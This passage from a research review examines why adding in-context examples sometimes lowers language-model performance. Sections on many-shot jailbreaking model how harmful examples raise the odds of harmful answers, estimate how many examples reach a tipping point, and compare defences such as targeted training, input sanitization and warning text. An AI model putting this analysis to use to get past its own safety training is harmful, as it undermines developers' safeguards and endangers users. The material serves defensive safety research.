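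odds after n examples = prior odds × r^n

Suppose that the prior odds on a harmful pattern are 1 to 100,000 and that each example multiplies them by 1.1. The odds are even when 1.1^n reaches 100,000, so

n = ln 100,000 / ln 1.1 ≈ 121

If further safety training cuts the prior odds to 1 in 10 billion, the harmful pattern starts out 100,000 times less likely than before, but it takes only twice as many examples, about 242, to make the odds even. Each example multiplies the odds, so the number needed grows with the logarithm of the prior odds against the pattern. At the original prior odds, halving the effect of each example, from a 10% increase in the odds to 5%, raises the number needed almost as much, to 236.

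| Examples | Weight on the harmful pattern, 1 to 100,000 and ratio 1.1 | 1 in 10 billion and ratio 1.1 | 1 to 100,000 and ratio 1.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.1% | under 0.001% | 0.01% |
| 100 | 12% | under 0.001% | 0.1% |
| 150 | 94% | 0.02% | 1.5% |
| 200 | 99.9% | 1.9% | 15% |
| 250 | over 99.9% | 69% | 66% |
| 300 | over 99.9% | 99.6% | 96% |

A developer who tested the second model with up to 150 examples would conclude that the training had solved the problem. In the first column, the weight rises from 9% at about 97 examples to 91% at 145, so a test with a few dozen examples would miss this rise.

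If the prior is above zero and r is above 1, enough examples will raise the odds above even. Anil and colleagues cite a similar theoretical result by Wolf and colleagues, that if a model does Bayesian inference over its prompt, then for any behaviour the model is capable of, some long enough prompt will elicit it. Reducing r to exactly 1 would prevent this, because each further example would then leave the odds unchanged.

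### Why the law cannot turn downward

Under the Bayesian law, adding examples can never make the demonstrated output less likely. The predicted probability is a weighted average over tasks, and each example shifts weight from tasks that make it unlikely to tasks that make it likely.

If two tasks have equal weight, and one gives the demonstrated output a probability of 0.9 while the other gives it 0.3, the average is 0.6. After one example, the weights become 0.75 and 0.25, and the average rises to 0.75. After a second, they are 0.9 and 0.1, and the average is 0.84. Further examples move the average toward 0.9 in smaller and smaller steps.

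The general proof is short. One more example multiplies each weight by P(m) and then rescales the weights to add up to 1. Writing E for the average under the current weights, the prediction moves from E[P] to E[P²] / E[P], so the change is

p(n+1) − p(n) = (E[P²] − E[P]²) / E[P]

The numerator is the variance of P, which measures how much P differs across tasks. A variance is never negative, so the prediction rises while P differs across tasks and stays level once P is the same for all of them. The power law's prediction also never falls when C and α are positive, because its NLL only decreases.

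According to the law, adding correct examples should never lower the probability of a correct output. Yet Rafiei Oskooei and colleagues found that two of the Gemini models they tested did worse with 625 correct code translations in the prompt than with 25. The law also can't explain the dip in harmful responses that some researchers have found at middle prompt lengths, so results like these must have another cause.

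One omission is that real examples differ from each other and from the new case. Lin and Lee (2024), in *Dual Operating Modes of In-Context Learning*, analyse an ideal predictor trained on number pairs generated by straight-line functions with some noise. The functions come in groups, such as one with slopes near +1 and another with slopes near −1. Given new pairs, the predictor can change how much weight it gives to each group, which amounts to retrieving a skill it already has, or revise its estimate of the function within a group, which amounts to learning a new skill. As the number of examples grows, the main adjustment shifts from retrieval to learning.

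This predictor is fully Bayesian, but its error can rise at first if the earliest examples happen to point to the wrong group, then fall as learning corrects the mistake. Lin and Lee offer this as an explanation for why a language model sometimes gets worse with a few examples before it gets better. The drop in GPT-3's LAMBADA score with one example could be such a case.

The error can also fall and then rise if the examples have wrong labels. A few mislabelled examples may still be enough to retrieve the right skill, because their inputs show what kind of task it is. With more examples, the predictor begins to learn the wrong labels. Lin and Lee report this pattern in Mistral 7B, Mixtral 8×7B, Llama 2 and GPT-4. This would explain why random labels hurt performance so little in Min and colleagues' experiments, which used only 16 examples.

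The evidence view can therefore explain some over-prompting when the examples are misleading, but it is a much worse explanation when they are correct and representative. Extra data can make an ideal Bayesian predictor do worse on a particular task, but it cannot lower the predictor's expected performance averaged over all the tasks its prior covers, because the predictor could always have ignored the data.

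### How well the law fits real models

Arora and colleagues first tested the Bayesian law on small models that they trained from scratch on sequences from five random processes. All five were equally common in training, so their priors should have been equal, and the fitted priors roughly were. When the researchers fitted the law to the first 5% of each curve and predicted the rest, its error was 4.9% of the average probability. The power law's error was 6.2%, and two other formulas did worse.

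The results for full-sized models are less decisive. Arora and colleagues tested seven Llama and Gemma models, ranging from 1 billion to 405 billion weights, by filling their context windows with examples from reasoning tests, personality questions and harmful requests. All four formulas had an average error of about 16% to 17%, and most of the differences between them could be due to chance. Because formulas with no Bayesian basis fit equally well, they do not claim to have shown that language models are Bayesian learners.

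They also discarded the last 10% of each context window because many of the models degraded there. That is reasonable for studying learning from examples on its own, but it removes the part of the curve where a downturn was most likely. The remaining fits therefore provide little evidence on whether real curves ever turn down.

Stronger support comes from Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, who changed the prior and the number of examples separately. To change the prior, they used activation steering, which adds a fixed set of numbers to a model's internal state as it processes the prompt. They computed those numbers by comparing the model's internal state on text that shows a trait with its state on text that does not. If steering changes the prior while examples supply evidence, the two should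 add up on a logarithmic scale:

ln odds = a × m + b + γ × n^β

Here m is the strength of the steering, b is the log prior odds without steering, and a and γ are constants that convert steering and examples into changes in the log odds. In the plain Bayesian law β is 1, so every example counts equally. Bigelow and colleagues allow β to be less than 1, so later examples count for less.

They tested this mainly on Llama 3.1 8B, with yes/no questions about five personas that the model would not normally adopt, including a narcissist and a moral nihilist. For steering strengths left out of the fit, the correlation between the formula's predicted probabilities and the actual ones averaged 0.98. The formula also predicted the tipping point, the number of examples at which the persona becomes the more likely choice, with a correlation of 0.97. Steering towards a persona lowered this number and steering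 away from it raised it, as the account predicts.

When β is below 1, lowering the prior delays the tipping point more than the plain law suggests. Suppose that β is 0.5 and that prior odds of 1 to 100,000 still become even at 121 examples. Prior odds of 1 to 10 billion would then become even at 484 examples instead of 242, so the extra safety training in the earlier example would delay the tipping point by 363 examples instead of 121. Enough examples would still reach the tipping point, but they are more likely to fill the context window first.

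Bigelow and colleagues chose tasks on which they expected many examples to help a lot and to bring the model close to 100% within 128 examples, so their experiment could not have shown which tasks get worse with more examples. Their formula predicts these rising curves very well, but it fits averages over many prompts, and the largest model they tested has 9 billion weights.

### Defences that lower the start and defences that slow the learning

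On the evidence view, a defence can make harmful behaviour less likely at the outset, which raises C, or weaken the effect of each harmful example, which lowers α. Under the power law with C at 10 and α at 0.5, the answer in the earlier table reached a probability of 54% at 256 examples. Reaching that probability would take 1,024 examples if a defence doubled C, and 65,536 if it halved α instead.

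Ordinary safety training appears to make harmful answers less likely when a prompt has few examples, but it does not appear to reduce α. Anil and colleagues tracked versions of Claude 2.0 and found this pattern with both supervised training, in which a model imitates good answers, and reinforcement learning, in which it gets a reward for them. They note that making harmful answers less likely in this way could be enough for a model with a limited context window, but the windows of leading models have since grown to a million tokens or more.

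Arora and colleagues reached a similar conclusion by comparing Llama 3.1 8B with and without instruction training. The trained version had lower priors for harmful behaviour, but with enough examples the weight on that behaviour still rose to its maximum. In their small models, though, the outcome depended on the training method. Training the models to imitate good outputs mainly changed the priors, and did so more slowly in larger models. Training on pairs of preferred and rejected outputs also changed the model's knowledge of each task, including the one the training was meant to favour.

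Researchers have also trained models directly on many-shot attacks, with conflicting results. Anil and colleagues trained a model to give harmless answers to attacks with up to ten examples, then tested it on attacks with up to 30. The starting probability fell again, but α hardly changed. *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* (2025), by Ackerman and Panickssery, reports that similar training can flatten the curve. Panickssery is an author of both papers.

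Ackerman and Panickssery trained Llama 3.1 8B on about 4,000 examples. Some showed the model refusing at the end of a many-shot attack, and others were normal conversations. They combined this training with input sanitization, which strips a user's text of the markers that separate the user's turns from the model's. The table shows how often the model, without sanitization, gave an answer that Claude 3.5 Sonnet judged inappropriate.

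| Share of inappropriate answers | 0 examples | 4 | 48 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insults, before training | 2% | 42% | 96% |
| Insults, after training | 2% | 2% | 0% |
| Harmful questions, before | 5% | 4% | 44% |
| Harmful questions, after | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| Harmful questions from a source not used in training, before | 1% | 6% | 29% |
| The same questions, after | 0% | 0% | 1% |

The first row illustrates the evidence view. The model almost never insulted anyone without examples, but did so nearly every time with 48. Training removed the effect within this range. Sanitization alone stopped nearly all the harmful answers to questions but still left insults in 73% of responses. Ackerman and Panickssery suspect that sanitization worked as well as it did partly because a small model has trouble reading a conversation without its usual markers.

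The probabilities behind the table show that the defence stopped the model learning from further examples for insults, but only slowed the learning for the first set of harmful questions. For insults, the slope of the fitted line went from −0.013 to about zero. For the harmful questions, it was still −0.011 after training, half the −0.022 with sanitization alone. Ackerman and Panickssery estimate that the trained model would start giving harmful answers to those questions at around 256 examples, or 32,000 tokens, which is four times the 8,192 tokens they had to work with.

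The two teams also tested different ranges of attack length. Anil and colleagues tested attacks with up to three times as many examples as their training had used. Ackerman and Panickssery trained on attacks with 8 to 65 examples and tested up to 48, so their model never faced an attack longer than those it had trained on. They attribute their success to including sanitized attacks in the training data, but the difference in range could explain part of it. Whether targeted training still works at several times its training length remains unknown, and this is the most important question for models with long context windows.

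On this view, a model responds to harmful and useful examples in the same way, so weakening one response could also weaken the other. Ackerman and Panickssery found little sign of that. The trained model did as well as the original on a puzzle that it could solve only by learning from up to 64 examples, and it refused fewer harmless requests. The main drawback was in style, as the judges preferred the original model's replies in normal conversations. The results mean that a model's response to examples can weaken for one kind of behaviour without weakening for all of them, which is encouraging for developers.

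Developers can also change the prompt instead of the model. On requests for deception with 205 harmful examples, Anil and colleagues' attack succeeded 61% of the time. Putting some examples of refusals in front lowered this only to 54%, as the evidence view would lead us to expect if a few counterexamples are weighed against 205 harmful ones. Adding warning text before and after the prompt lowered it to 2%. A warning may work better because it leads the model to treat the examples as evidence of an attack rather than as a pattern to continue.

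Anil and colleagues saw a similar trend with shorter attacks, but they don't report how the warning changes C or α. The warning could have slowed the learning or merely moved the tipping point beyond 205 examples. They also left open how much the warning would interfere with legitimate uses of long prompts.

Anthropic's *Many-shot jailbreaking* (2024), a post announcing the research, states that the company had warned other developers in advance and put mitigations in place on its own systems. Claude 2.0's results therefore describe a 2023 model and are not a guide to current products. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, reports that as of June 2026 Anthropic maintained that nobody had found a "universal jailbreak" for its Claude Mythos model. That claim covers all kinds of attacks and doesn't show how the model's rate of harmful responses changes as examples are added.

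### Whether in-context learning is Bayesian at all

The derivation assumes that a model updates its predictions as Bayes' rule requires, and direct tests of that assumption have gone badly. Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, checked whether models have the martingale property, which any Bayesian learner must have when the order of the data carries no information. After n observations, the learner's prediction for the next one must equal its average prediction for one further ahead:

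p(observation n+1 = z | first n) = p(observation n+k = z | first n)

Suppose a model has seen 50 tosses of a biased coin and then generates tosses 51 to 74 itself. Its probability of heads on toss 75, averaged over many such runs, should equal its original probability for toss 51, because the tosses it generated contain no new information about the coin. If the average drifts, the model has changed its prediction without new evidence.

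Falck and colleagues ran this test on six models, including Llama 2 7B, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Most models passed on coin tosses when they generated 25 more, although GPT-4 often failed, and failures became more common when the models generated 100. Every model they compared except GPT-3.5 clearly failed on numbers drawn from a bell curve. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 both failed on short descriptions of patients' symptoms and diagnoses. For some models, uncertainty about the coin also shrank too slowly as the data increased. They conclude that in-context learning is not Bayesian, but acknowledge that their tasks are small and artificial.

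A Bayesian learner that knows the order of the examples is arbitrary would give the same answer however they were arranged, so the order effects that Zhao and colleagues and Wang and colleagues found also suggest that the models are not learning from examples in this way.

Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, accept that these results rule out an exact match, but argue that it is more useful to ask how much the deviations reduce predictive accuracy. They gave two Qwen2.5 models sequences of symbols and measured how far their predictions fell short of an ideal Bayesian predictor's, in bits (a fair coin toss carries 1 bit). After 256 symbols, the gap was between 0.011 and 0.039 bits per prediction, and the larger model did better.

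A learner that only counted how often each symbol had appeared would also do well after 256 symbols, so a small gap at that point doesn't prove much. Chlon and colleagues therefore also compared the models with such a learner. The models' predictions were closer to the Bayesian ones than to the counting learner's, and the difference was largest when there were few symbols to count. This is better evidence that the models' predictions reflect a prior, but the tasks were about as artificial as Falck and colleagues'.

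Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *From Drift to Coherence*, ran the test on ordinary multiple-choice questions. They had Llama 3.1 8B answer the same question many times in a row, with its earlier answers left in the prompt, and calculated its exact probabilities at each step. The average prediction drifted over roughly the first five answers and then settled. Kim and colleagues point out that a stable average is necessary for the martingale property but doesn't prove it. Falck and colleagues saw the opposite timing with coin tosses, where short sequences passed and long ones failed, so whether a model looks Bayesian seems to depend on the task. *Position* (2026), a paper on coordinating AI agents, draws the same conclusion from the wider literature and suggests that mixed training data and prompt design both play a part.

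The evidence view can explain many-shot jailbreaking even if models only approximate Bayesian updating. It requires that examples push a model in the direction they show and that their effects accumulate in a roughly predictable way. The experiments of Anil, Arora, Bigelow and their colleagues support both. Exact updating matters much more for the proof that more examples cannot make performance worse, because that proof applies to an ideal learner. A model that only approximates one can get worse with more examples without contradicting the proof.

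## The view that prompt length does the damage

Language models often do worse when given more text, even text unrelated to the task, although an ideal learner would do no worse on average. On the second view, this is why performance falls as demonstrations are added. They make the prompt longer, and a longer prompt lowers performance whatever it contains. People who hold this view can accept that examples carry useful information. They add that each example also lengthens the prompt, and that beyond some point the extra length hurts more than another example helps.

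If prompt length does the damage, filler should do about as much harm as surplus examples of the same length, and shortening the prompt should undo the harm.

### Losses with nothing to distract the model

The strongest evidence comes from Du, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*. They took short problems that models usually solve, split each into the facts and the question, and inserted up to 30,000 tokens of filler between the two. To check that a model could still find the facts, they separately asked it to recite them word for word. With essays as filler, Llama 3.1 8B recited 970 of 1,000 problems from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, without an error. Its accuracy with the filler was still 24.2% lower than on the short versions.

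Du and colleagues then replaced the essays with blank spaces, and accuracy still fell on every task for both small models they tested. Finally, they masked the filler so that the model could not use it. The only remaining difference from the short problem was the distance between the facts and the question.

| Task | Llama 3.1 8B, no filler | 30,000 masked tokens | Mistral 7B, no filler | 30,000 masked tokens |
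|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add three of 50 listed numbers | 97.0% | 47.0% | 66.0% | 32.0% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 86.1% | 66.5% | 64.5% | 49.4% |
| MMLU | 62.8% | 41.7% | 53.8% | 42.0% |
| HumanEval (short programs) | 57.3% | 7.3% | 34.8% | 26.9% |

These losses are large, but a few-shot prompt keeps the new problem and its facts together at the end. Du and colleagues also ran a test closer to this layout, with the blank spaces first, followed by the facts and then the question. Accuracy in that test fell by up to 20% for Llama and 17% for Mistral.

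Larger models mostly lost much less. With 30,000 blank tokens between the facts and the question, GPT-4o lost 7.0 points on GSM8K, 3.1 on HumanEval, 1.0 on MMLU and nothing on the addition task. Gemini 2.0 gained 6.2 points on GSM8K. A Claude model lost 67.6 points on MMLU but only 6.0 on GSM8K, and a gap that wide suggests a separate fault in the MMLU runs. All of these models date from early 2025 or earlier.

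### How length could do harm

One proposed mechanism is attention dilution. To process a token, a model takes a weighted average of information from the tokens before it. It computes a relevance score for each of them and turns the scores into weights, called attention, with the softmax function:

weight of token j = e^(score of j) / Σ e^(score of k)

where Σ means the sum over all the tokens k. The weights add up to 1, so every extra token takes a share, however irrelevant it is. Suppose one token matters and its score is 5 higher than all the others. It gets 60% of the attention among 100 other tokens, 13% among 1,000, 1.5% among 10,000 and 0.15% among 100,000.

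*Let's (not) just put things in Context* (2025) reports this pattern in real models. As the context grew, attention on the relevant text collapsed and accuracy fell. A method that restored some of the attention also restored some of the accuracy. Changes to training can also increase this attention. In one example from *FocuSFT* (2026), 13.5% of a model's attention went to the content of a 4,096-token prompt after standard fine-tuning, compared with 41.4% after a modified method.

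Other proposed remedies change the formula. *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* (2026) attributes failures to find the right document in a very large collection to dilution. It tests multiplying the scores by a factor that grows with the logarithm of the collection's size, and it also tests keeping only the 256 most promising documents. *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* (2025) replaces softmax with a function that can give a token zero weight.

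Most of this work concerns prompts with one relevant passage among irrelevant ones. Nearly all demonstrations, however, are relevant to the task, and spreading attention over 500 correct examples may work like averaging them. Diluted attention explains the harm better when only a few examples resemble the new case, or when the examples draw attention away from the new case.

Models also tend to use the beginning and end of a prompt better than the middle. *Lost in the Middle at Birth* (2026) attributes this to the design of the network. A token can draw only on earlier tokens, so the first ones influence everything after them, while direct connections between layers preserve the most recent ones. In the first 100 steps of training a small Qwen2 model, the dip in the middle deepened relative to the end. Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026), in *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in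 Transformers*, derive a similar pattern but say only that it is "often U-shaped". *An Adjoint-Sensitivity Framework for Lost-in-the-Middle Phenomena in Causal Residual Transformers* (2026) doesn't show that the pattern is inevitable either, because its proof needs conditions beyond the network's design.

*Lost in the Middle* (2025) offers a rival explanation, that models learn the pattern because their training tasks reward recall of early and recent material. If so, different training might restore recall of material in the middle.

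Whichever account is right, if models neglect the middle of a prompt, their performance should level off as examples are added rather than fall. A model that ignored 400 of 500 examples would still have the other 100, and the new case comes at the end of the prompt, where models use information well.

Another possibility is that models see few very long texts in training and so get little practice at relating distant tokens. Du and colleagues favour this explanation. It fits their masked test, which dilution cannot explain because masked tokens get no attention. It does not easily explain why performance also fell when they kept the facts next to the question, since the important distances stayed short, but dilution could. "Length alone" therefore probably covers at least two separate effects, and *Let's (not) just put things in Context* ranks dilution above the shortage of long training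 texts.

### Shorter reasoning and fewer checks

Newer models often write out long reasoning before they answer, and extra text in the prompt can shorten that reasoning. In *Reasoning Shift*, Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev (2026) gave five reasoning models 400 olympiad-level mathematics problems, both on their own and after 64,000 tokens of Shakespeare's plays, which the prompt labelled as old data.

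| Model | Accuracy, problem alone | After Shakespeare | Reasoning tokens, problem alone | After Shakespeare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 73.8% | 64.0% | 24,180 | 11,876 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 74.5% | 67.8% | 28,771 | 16,415 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 72.7% | 67.0% | 9,240 | 6,252 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 74.8% | 70.8% | 29,615 | 23,380 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 82.8% | 80.3% | 23,090 | 19,879 |

The models whose reasoning shrank by the largest percentage also lost the most accuracy, although Gemini's loss of 2.5 points could be due to chance. The relevance of the added text made little difference. When Rodionov and colleagues replaced Shakespeare with mathematical lemmas and proofs, gpt-oss-120b scored 63.5% and Qwen3.5-27B scored 68.0%, almost the same as with Shakespeare.

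Most of the missing reasoning was the model checking answers it had already reached. On an easier mathematics test, Qwen3-32B reached its first candidate answer 12% sooner with the irrelevant text, but its reasoning after that point was 36% shorter. To test whether the prompt caused this, the researchers took nearly finished reasoning, removed the last 64 tokens and had the model rewrite them under different prompts. The model ended its reasoning within those tokens 21% of the time with no irrelevant text and 46% of the time with 16,000 irrelevant tokens. With the longer prompt, it also used words such as "wait" and "alternatively" less often, and it reported higher confidence when it reread the same reasoning.

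Skipped checks explain only part of the lost accuracy. When Rodionov and colleagues made Gemma check its work again, its score rose from 67.0% to 68.3% with the Shakespeare text still in the prompt and to 71.8% with it removed. The extra text therefore made the checks less effective as well as less frequent. Fine-tuning on prompts with irrelevant text brought a small Olmo 3 model's reasoning back to nearly its normal length, but the model still scored 2.3 points lower with 32,000 irrelevant tokens than without them.

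Shorter reasoning can also be harmless. With one unrelated exchange earlier in the conversation, Gemini 3 Flash Preview used 74% fewer reasoning tokens on graduate-level science questions and lost only 0.9 points. In Chung and colleagues' geometry experiment, more demonstrations shortened Qwen3-14B's reasoning and improved its answers. In *Lost in the Noise*, Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026) found that longer reasoning was associated with lower accuracy when prompts contained distracting text. Researchers therefore need to measure accuracy to tell whether a change in reasoning length is harmful.

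### Cutting long examples down to size

If prompt length causes the damage, shortening the prompt should undo it. Du and colleagues had Mistral 7B first recite the facts it needed from a long prompt, then solve the problem from the recitation alone. With about 26,000 tokens of filler in the long prompt, this method raised the model's GSM8K score from 35.5% to 66.7%.

*Revisiting LLMs as Context Engineers* reports the most direct test with demonstrations. The researchers tested Ministral 3 8B on MATH500, a set of competition problems, using two sets of demonstrations. One was a random choice of solved problems. For the other, they took problems that the model sometimes got wrong, which had much longer solutions, and picked the ones most similar to the new problem.

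| Prompt | Average tokens | Accuracy | Answers that matched a demonstration's answer instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| No demonstrations | not given | 87.5% | none possible |
| 3 random demonstrations | 3,859 | 68.1% | 15.1% |
| 1 long demonstration | 3,807 | 68.5% | 14.9% |
| 3 long demonstrations | 11,112 | 26.5% | 64.3% |

Cutting the long set to the length of the random one restored accuracy to about 68%. But the cut also reduced three demonstrations to one, so the test doesn't separate the effect of length from the effect of the number of demonstrations. Even the shorter prompts did far worse than prompts with no demonstrations.

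The last column shows that, with three long demonstrations, the model usually gave the answer to one of the demonstration problems instead of the new one. Among the remaining answers, about 74% were correct, compared with about 80% for the two shorter prompts. Most of the collapse in accuracy therefore came from answering the wrong question. A longer prompt may make that mistake more likely, but blank filler could not cause it, because filler contains no other question to answer. The effect also depends on the model. Gemma 4 scored higher with three long demonstrations (74.1%) than with none (67.7%), although better formatting of its answers could account for much of that gain.

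In a second experiment, the researchers tried to hold the quality of the demonstrations constant. They wrote a close variant of each test problem, with a worked solution, and used it as an ideal demonstration. Accuracy was clearly higher with one such demonstration than with no demonstrations or with unrelated ones. They then lengthened the prompt, either by repeating the ideal demonstration or by adding unrelated ones. Both methods raised accuracy at first, but as the prompt kept growing, accuracy eventually fell below the level with no demonstrations.

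*Revisiting LLMs as Context Engineers* concludes that prompt length alone can push performance below the baseline. This conclusion is slightly too strong, because repeating a demonstration also makes the model more likely to copy it. The researchers appear to have dropped variants with the same final answer as the original problem, in which case a model that copied the repeated answer would always be wrong. Padding the ideal demonstration with blank space would have been a cleaner test of length.

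### Refusals and harmful answers in long prompts

The length view also appears in safety research, where it competes with the power law for harmful answers. In *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested Llama 3.1, Llama 3.2 and Qwen 2.5, all released in 2024, with prompts of up to 128,000 tokens. As the prompts grew, the harmful-response rate typically rose, fell, and rose again near the maximum length. All three phases were clear only when the instructions also encouraged harmful answers. With safe instructions, the main change was the final rise.

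The rate followed the total length of the prompt more than the number of examples. At a given length, changing the number of examples mainly shifted the point at which the rate began to fall. How harmful the examples were also mattered little. A model that simply treated examples as evidence would not behave this way, and a power law cannot describe a dip. Kim and colleagues link the fall to the general loss of ability in long prompts, but acknowledge that they cannot explain the mechanism in detail.

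Kim and colleagues also saw no consistent benefit from variety, whereas Anil and colleagues found that a wider range of topics made an attack on Claude 2.0 more effective. Kim and colleagues suggest that the source of the examples explains the difference. Theirs came from public datasets, which safety training may already have covered, while Anil and colleagues generated new ones with a model that had no safety training.

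Length may also outweigh harmfulness only in models that have learned to resist harmful examples. Meta had trained Llama 3.1 to resist many-shot jailbreaking, and when Kim and colleagues tested the 8B base model, which had no instruction training, the harmfulness of the examples did make a clear difference. They also used only 50 test requests, so a rate near 50% has a standard error of about 7 points. Reshuffling the examples, as they did, does not reduce that error.

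Long prompts can also change how often models refuse when everything except the request is harmless. Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (2025), in *When Refusals Fail*, added up to 200,000 tokens of harmless filler to AgentHarm, a test of whether models that operate software tools will carry out harmful tasks. GPT-4.1-nano's refusal rate rose from about 5% to about 40%. Grok 4 Fast's rate started at about 80% and fell to about 10% according to the paper's summary, but only by half according to its results section. GPT-5 refused at a high rate throughout. DeepSeek-V3.1 refused slightly less at moderate lengths, then much more near the limit of its context window.

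In long prompts, a refusal rate partly measures confusion, so these changes do not translate directly into safety. By 200,000 tokens, Grok 4 Fast could not complete even the harmless versions of the tasks, so its lower refusal rate did not mean that it did more harm. GPT-4.1-nano refused more often, but its score on harmless tasks also fell from 80% to 40%. Hadeliya and colleagues suspect that something other than safety training triggered some of the refusals.

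Hadeliya and colleagues got their main results by placing filler after the task. In the two models they tested both ways, filler placed before the task did less damage. Demonstrations normally come before the new case, so the main results probably overstate the damage that an equally long set of examples would do.

### Gains in long prompts and losses in short ones

The code translation results were hard to explain by the information in the examples, but they fit the length view well, because the prompts with 625 examples were more than half a million tokens long.

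Other results fit this view much less well. When Zhang and colleagues increased the number of examples from 128 to 1,024, Qwen2.5-72B got worse on MNLI but better on SMCalFlow, which had the longer prompt. Kim and colleagues cite two studies, by Agarwal and colleagues and by Jiang and colleagues, that found consistent gains with prompts of up to a million tokens.

A shot-count curve shows only a net effect, so the length view could still be right. Length may have hurt Qwen2.5-72B on both tasks, with the SMCalFlow examples helping enough to outweigh the harm. This is plausible, but it would fit any curve unless the harm and the benefit were estimated separately. An experimenter could do this by keeping 128 MNLI examples and adding blank space until the prompt was as long as one with 1,024. If the score fell as far as it did with the real examples, length would explain the drop.

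The simplest form of this view also understates how much the prompt's content matters. Lee and colleagues tested models on 11 datasets with different kinds of distracting text. Gemini 2.5 Pro's average score fell from 77.8 to 70.8 with random documents, and to 48.0 with misleading text written to resemble the question. Surplus examples resemble the question too, so tests with blank filler may underestimate the harm they do.

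Prompt length also doesn't easily explain why performance falls when prompts are short. Tang and colleagues' requirements are mostly single sentences, so 160 of them probably take only a few thousand tokens. GPT-4o got worse on that task after about 20 requirements, but it lost only 2.1 points on MMLU in Du and colleagues' test with 7,500 blank tokens.

Losses after the first example are even harder to explain by prompt length, because one example adds so little text. The best counterevidence is in *Reasoning Shift*, where a few hundred irrelevant tokens shortened Qwen3.5-27B's reasoning by 18%, and just 128 raised how often Qwen3-32B ended its reasoning early from 21% to 26%. This effect might explain why a reasoning model does worse after a few short examples, but it cannot account for GPT-3's drop on DBPedia after one example, because GPT-3 answered without written reasoning. If 128 tokens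 are enough to change how a model reasons, the cause may be the presence of other material beside the problem rather than the length of the prompt.

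## The view that examples disturb what the model already does well

The third view is that a capable model already has a good default way of doing a task without examples, and that examples draw it away from that default. This would explain why a single short example can lower a model's score.

The strongest case for this view rests on how little a few examples can add. A current model has processed a vast number of complaints in training, so it learns almost nothing from five more about what a complaint is. But the examples do change the text the model has to continue, which can make its answers worse. The model may copy an answer from an example or rely on a surface feature, such as a word that appears in all the complaints. If the examples contain only answers, it may leave out reasoning it would otherwise have written. If they include reasoning, it may imitate a style that works less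 well for it than its own. All of this can happen in a short prompt with correct labels. On this view, real models give examples more weight than they deserve, which an ideal learner would not do.

### One set of examples and two models

Suppose two models sort a shop's messages. Without examples, the weaker model gets 60% right and the stronger one gets 95%. Once the prompt contains examples, each model handles a share c of the messages by following the examples, and handles the rest by its default. If following the examples is right with probability e and the default is right with probability d, then

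accuracy = (1 − c) × d + c × e

and the change from adding examples is c × (e − d). Examples help if following them is more accurate than the default, and hurt if it is less accurate. The numbers below are invented.

| Examples | Share handled by following them (c) | Accuracy when following them (e) | Weaker model | Stronger model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | none | 60% | 95% |
| 1 | 40% | 50% | 56% | 77% |
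| 5 | 50% | 80% | 70% | 88% |
| 50 | 90% | 90% | 87% | 91% |

The same five examples raise the weaker model's accuracy by 10 points and lower the stronger model's by about 7. The stronger model's accuracy drops immediately and then partly recovers, as Llama 3.3 70B's did in news classification. It stays below 95% because following the examples gives at most 90% accuracy.

The calculation assumes that a model follows the examples equally often on messages it would have got right without them and on messages it would have got wrong. A model that followed the examples only when it was unsure would lose much less.

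### Losses from the first example

The clearest evidence of a sudden loss comes from vision-language models, which take images as well as text. Rostami (2026), in *In-Context Collapse in Vision-Language Models and How to Mitigate it?*, tested 11 openly available models on sorting images into four classes, where random guessing would score 25%. The images were photographs, pictures of clothing or computer-drawn shapes, and each demonstration was an image with its correct label.

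Without examples, Qwen2-VL-2B sorted 94% of the photographs correctly. It scored 43% with one example, 61% with two, 44% with 16 and 38% with 64. All its answers were valid labels, so bad formatting does not explain the drop in accuracy.

In three models whose output stayed well formed (Qwen2-VL-2B, Qwen2.5-VL-3B and LLaVA-1.6-Mistral-7B), the first example caused 86% to 100% of the total loss in accuracy, averaged over the three kinds of image. In two SmolVLM models, it caused at most 2%. Their accuracy fell gradually as the prompt grew and fewer of their answers were valid labels.

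This difference in timing points to two kinds of failure. If the damage builds up with the amount of text, one example should do little harm and 64 should do a lot. If the presence of any example changes how a model answers, most of the loss should come with the first one. Qwen2-VL-2B's score fell 51 points with the first example and only 5 more with the next 63, which took the prompt past 100,000 tokens. A shorter prompt could help a model whose output breaks down with length, but not one that goes wrong at the first example.

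The group with gradual losses is small, and Rostami elsewhere classes SmolVLM-2B as immune because it lost no more than 8 points on any kind of image. Rostami also writes that the collapse usually starts at four to eight examples, which does not fit the three models with sudden losses. Each score comes from only 25 test images per run, over two or three runs, which is enough to establish a drop of 51 points but too few to measure small changes.

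Copying the example's label accounts for nearly all of the first drop in accuracy. With one example in the prompt, 83% of Qwen2-VL-2B's answers matched that example's label. Copying could be right for at most about 25% of the test images, the share that belonged to the example's class. If the 17% of answers that didn't match the label were also right, the model's accuracy would be 42%, almost exactly what Rostami measured. With more examples, only 35% to 42% of answers matched the most recent label, too few for copying to explain every error.

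Small vision-language models may only appear to copy labels because they have trouble telling which of several images the question is about. Since the labels were correct, a model that named the example's image instead of the new one would give the same answer as a model that copied the label. Using wrong labels in the examples would distinguish the two explanations, because naming the image and copying its label would then give different answers.

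### Steady models that learn nothing

Rostami also replaced the class names with arbitrary ones, so a model could succeed only by learning from the examples. The table gives results for photographs. "Most examples" means 16 for the two Qwen2-VL models and 8 for the others.

| Model | Real names, no examples | Real names, most examples | Arbitrary names, most examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-2B | 94% | 44% | 35% |
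| LLaVA-1.6-Mistral-7B | 84% | 25% | 16% |
| Llama 3.2 11B | 84% | 24% | 16% |
| SmolVLM-2B | 80% | 73% | 31% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 96% | 79% | 80% |
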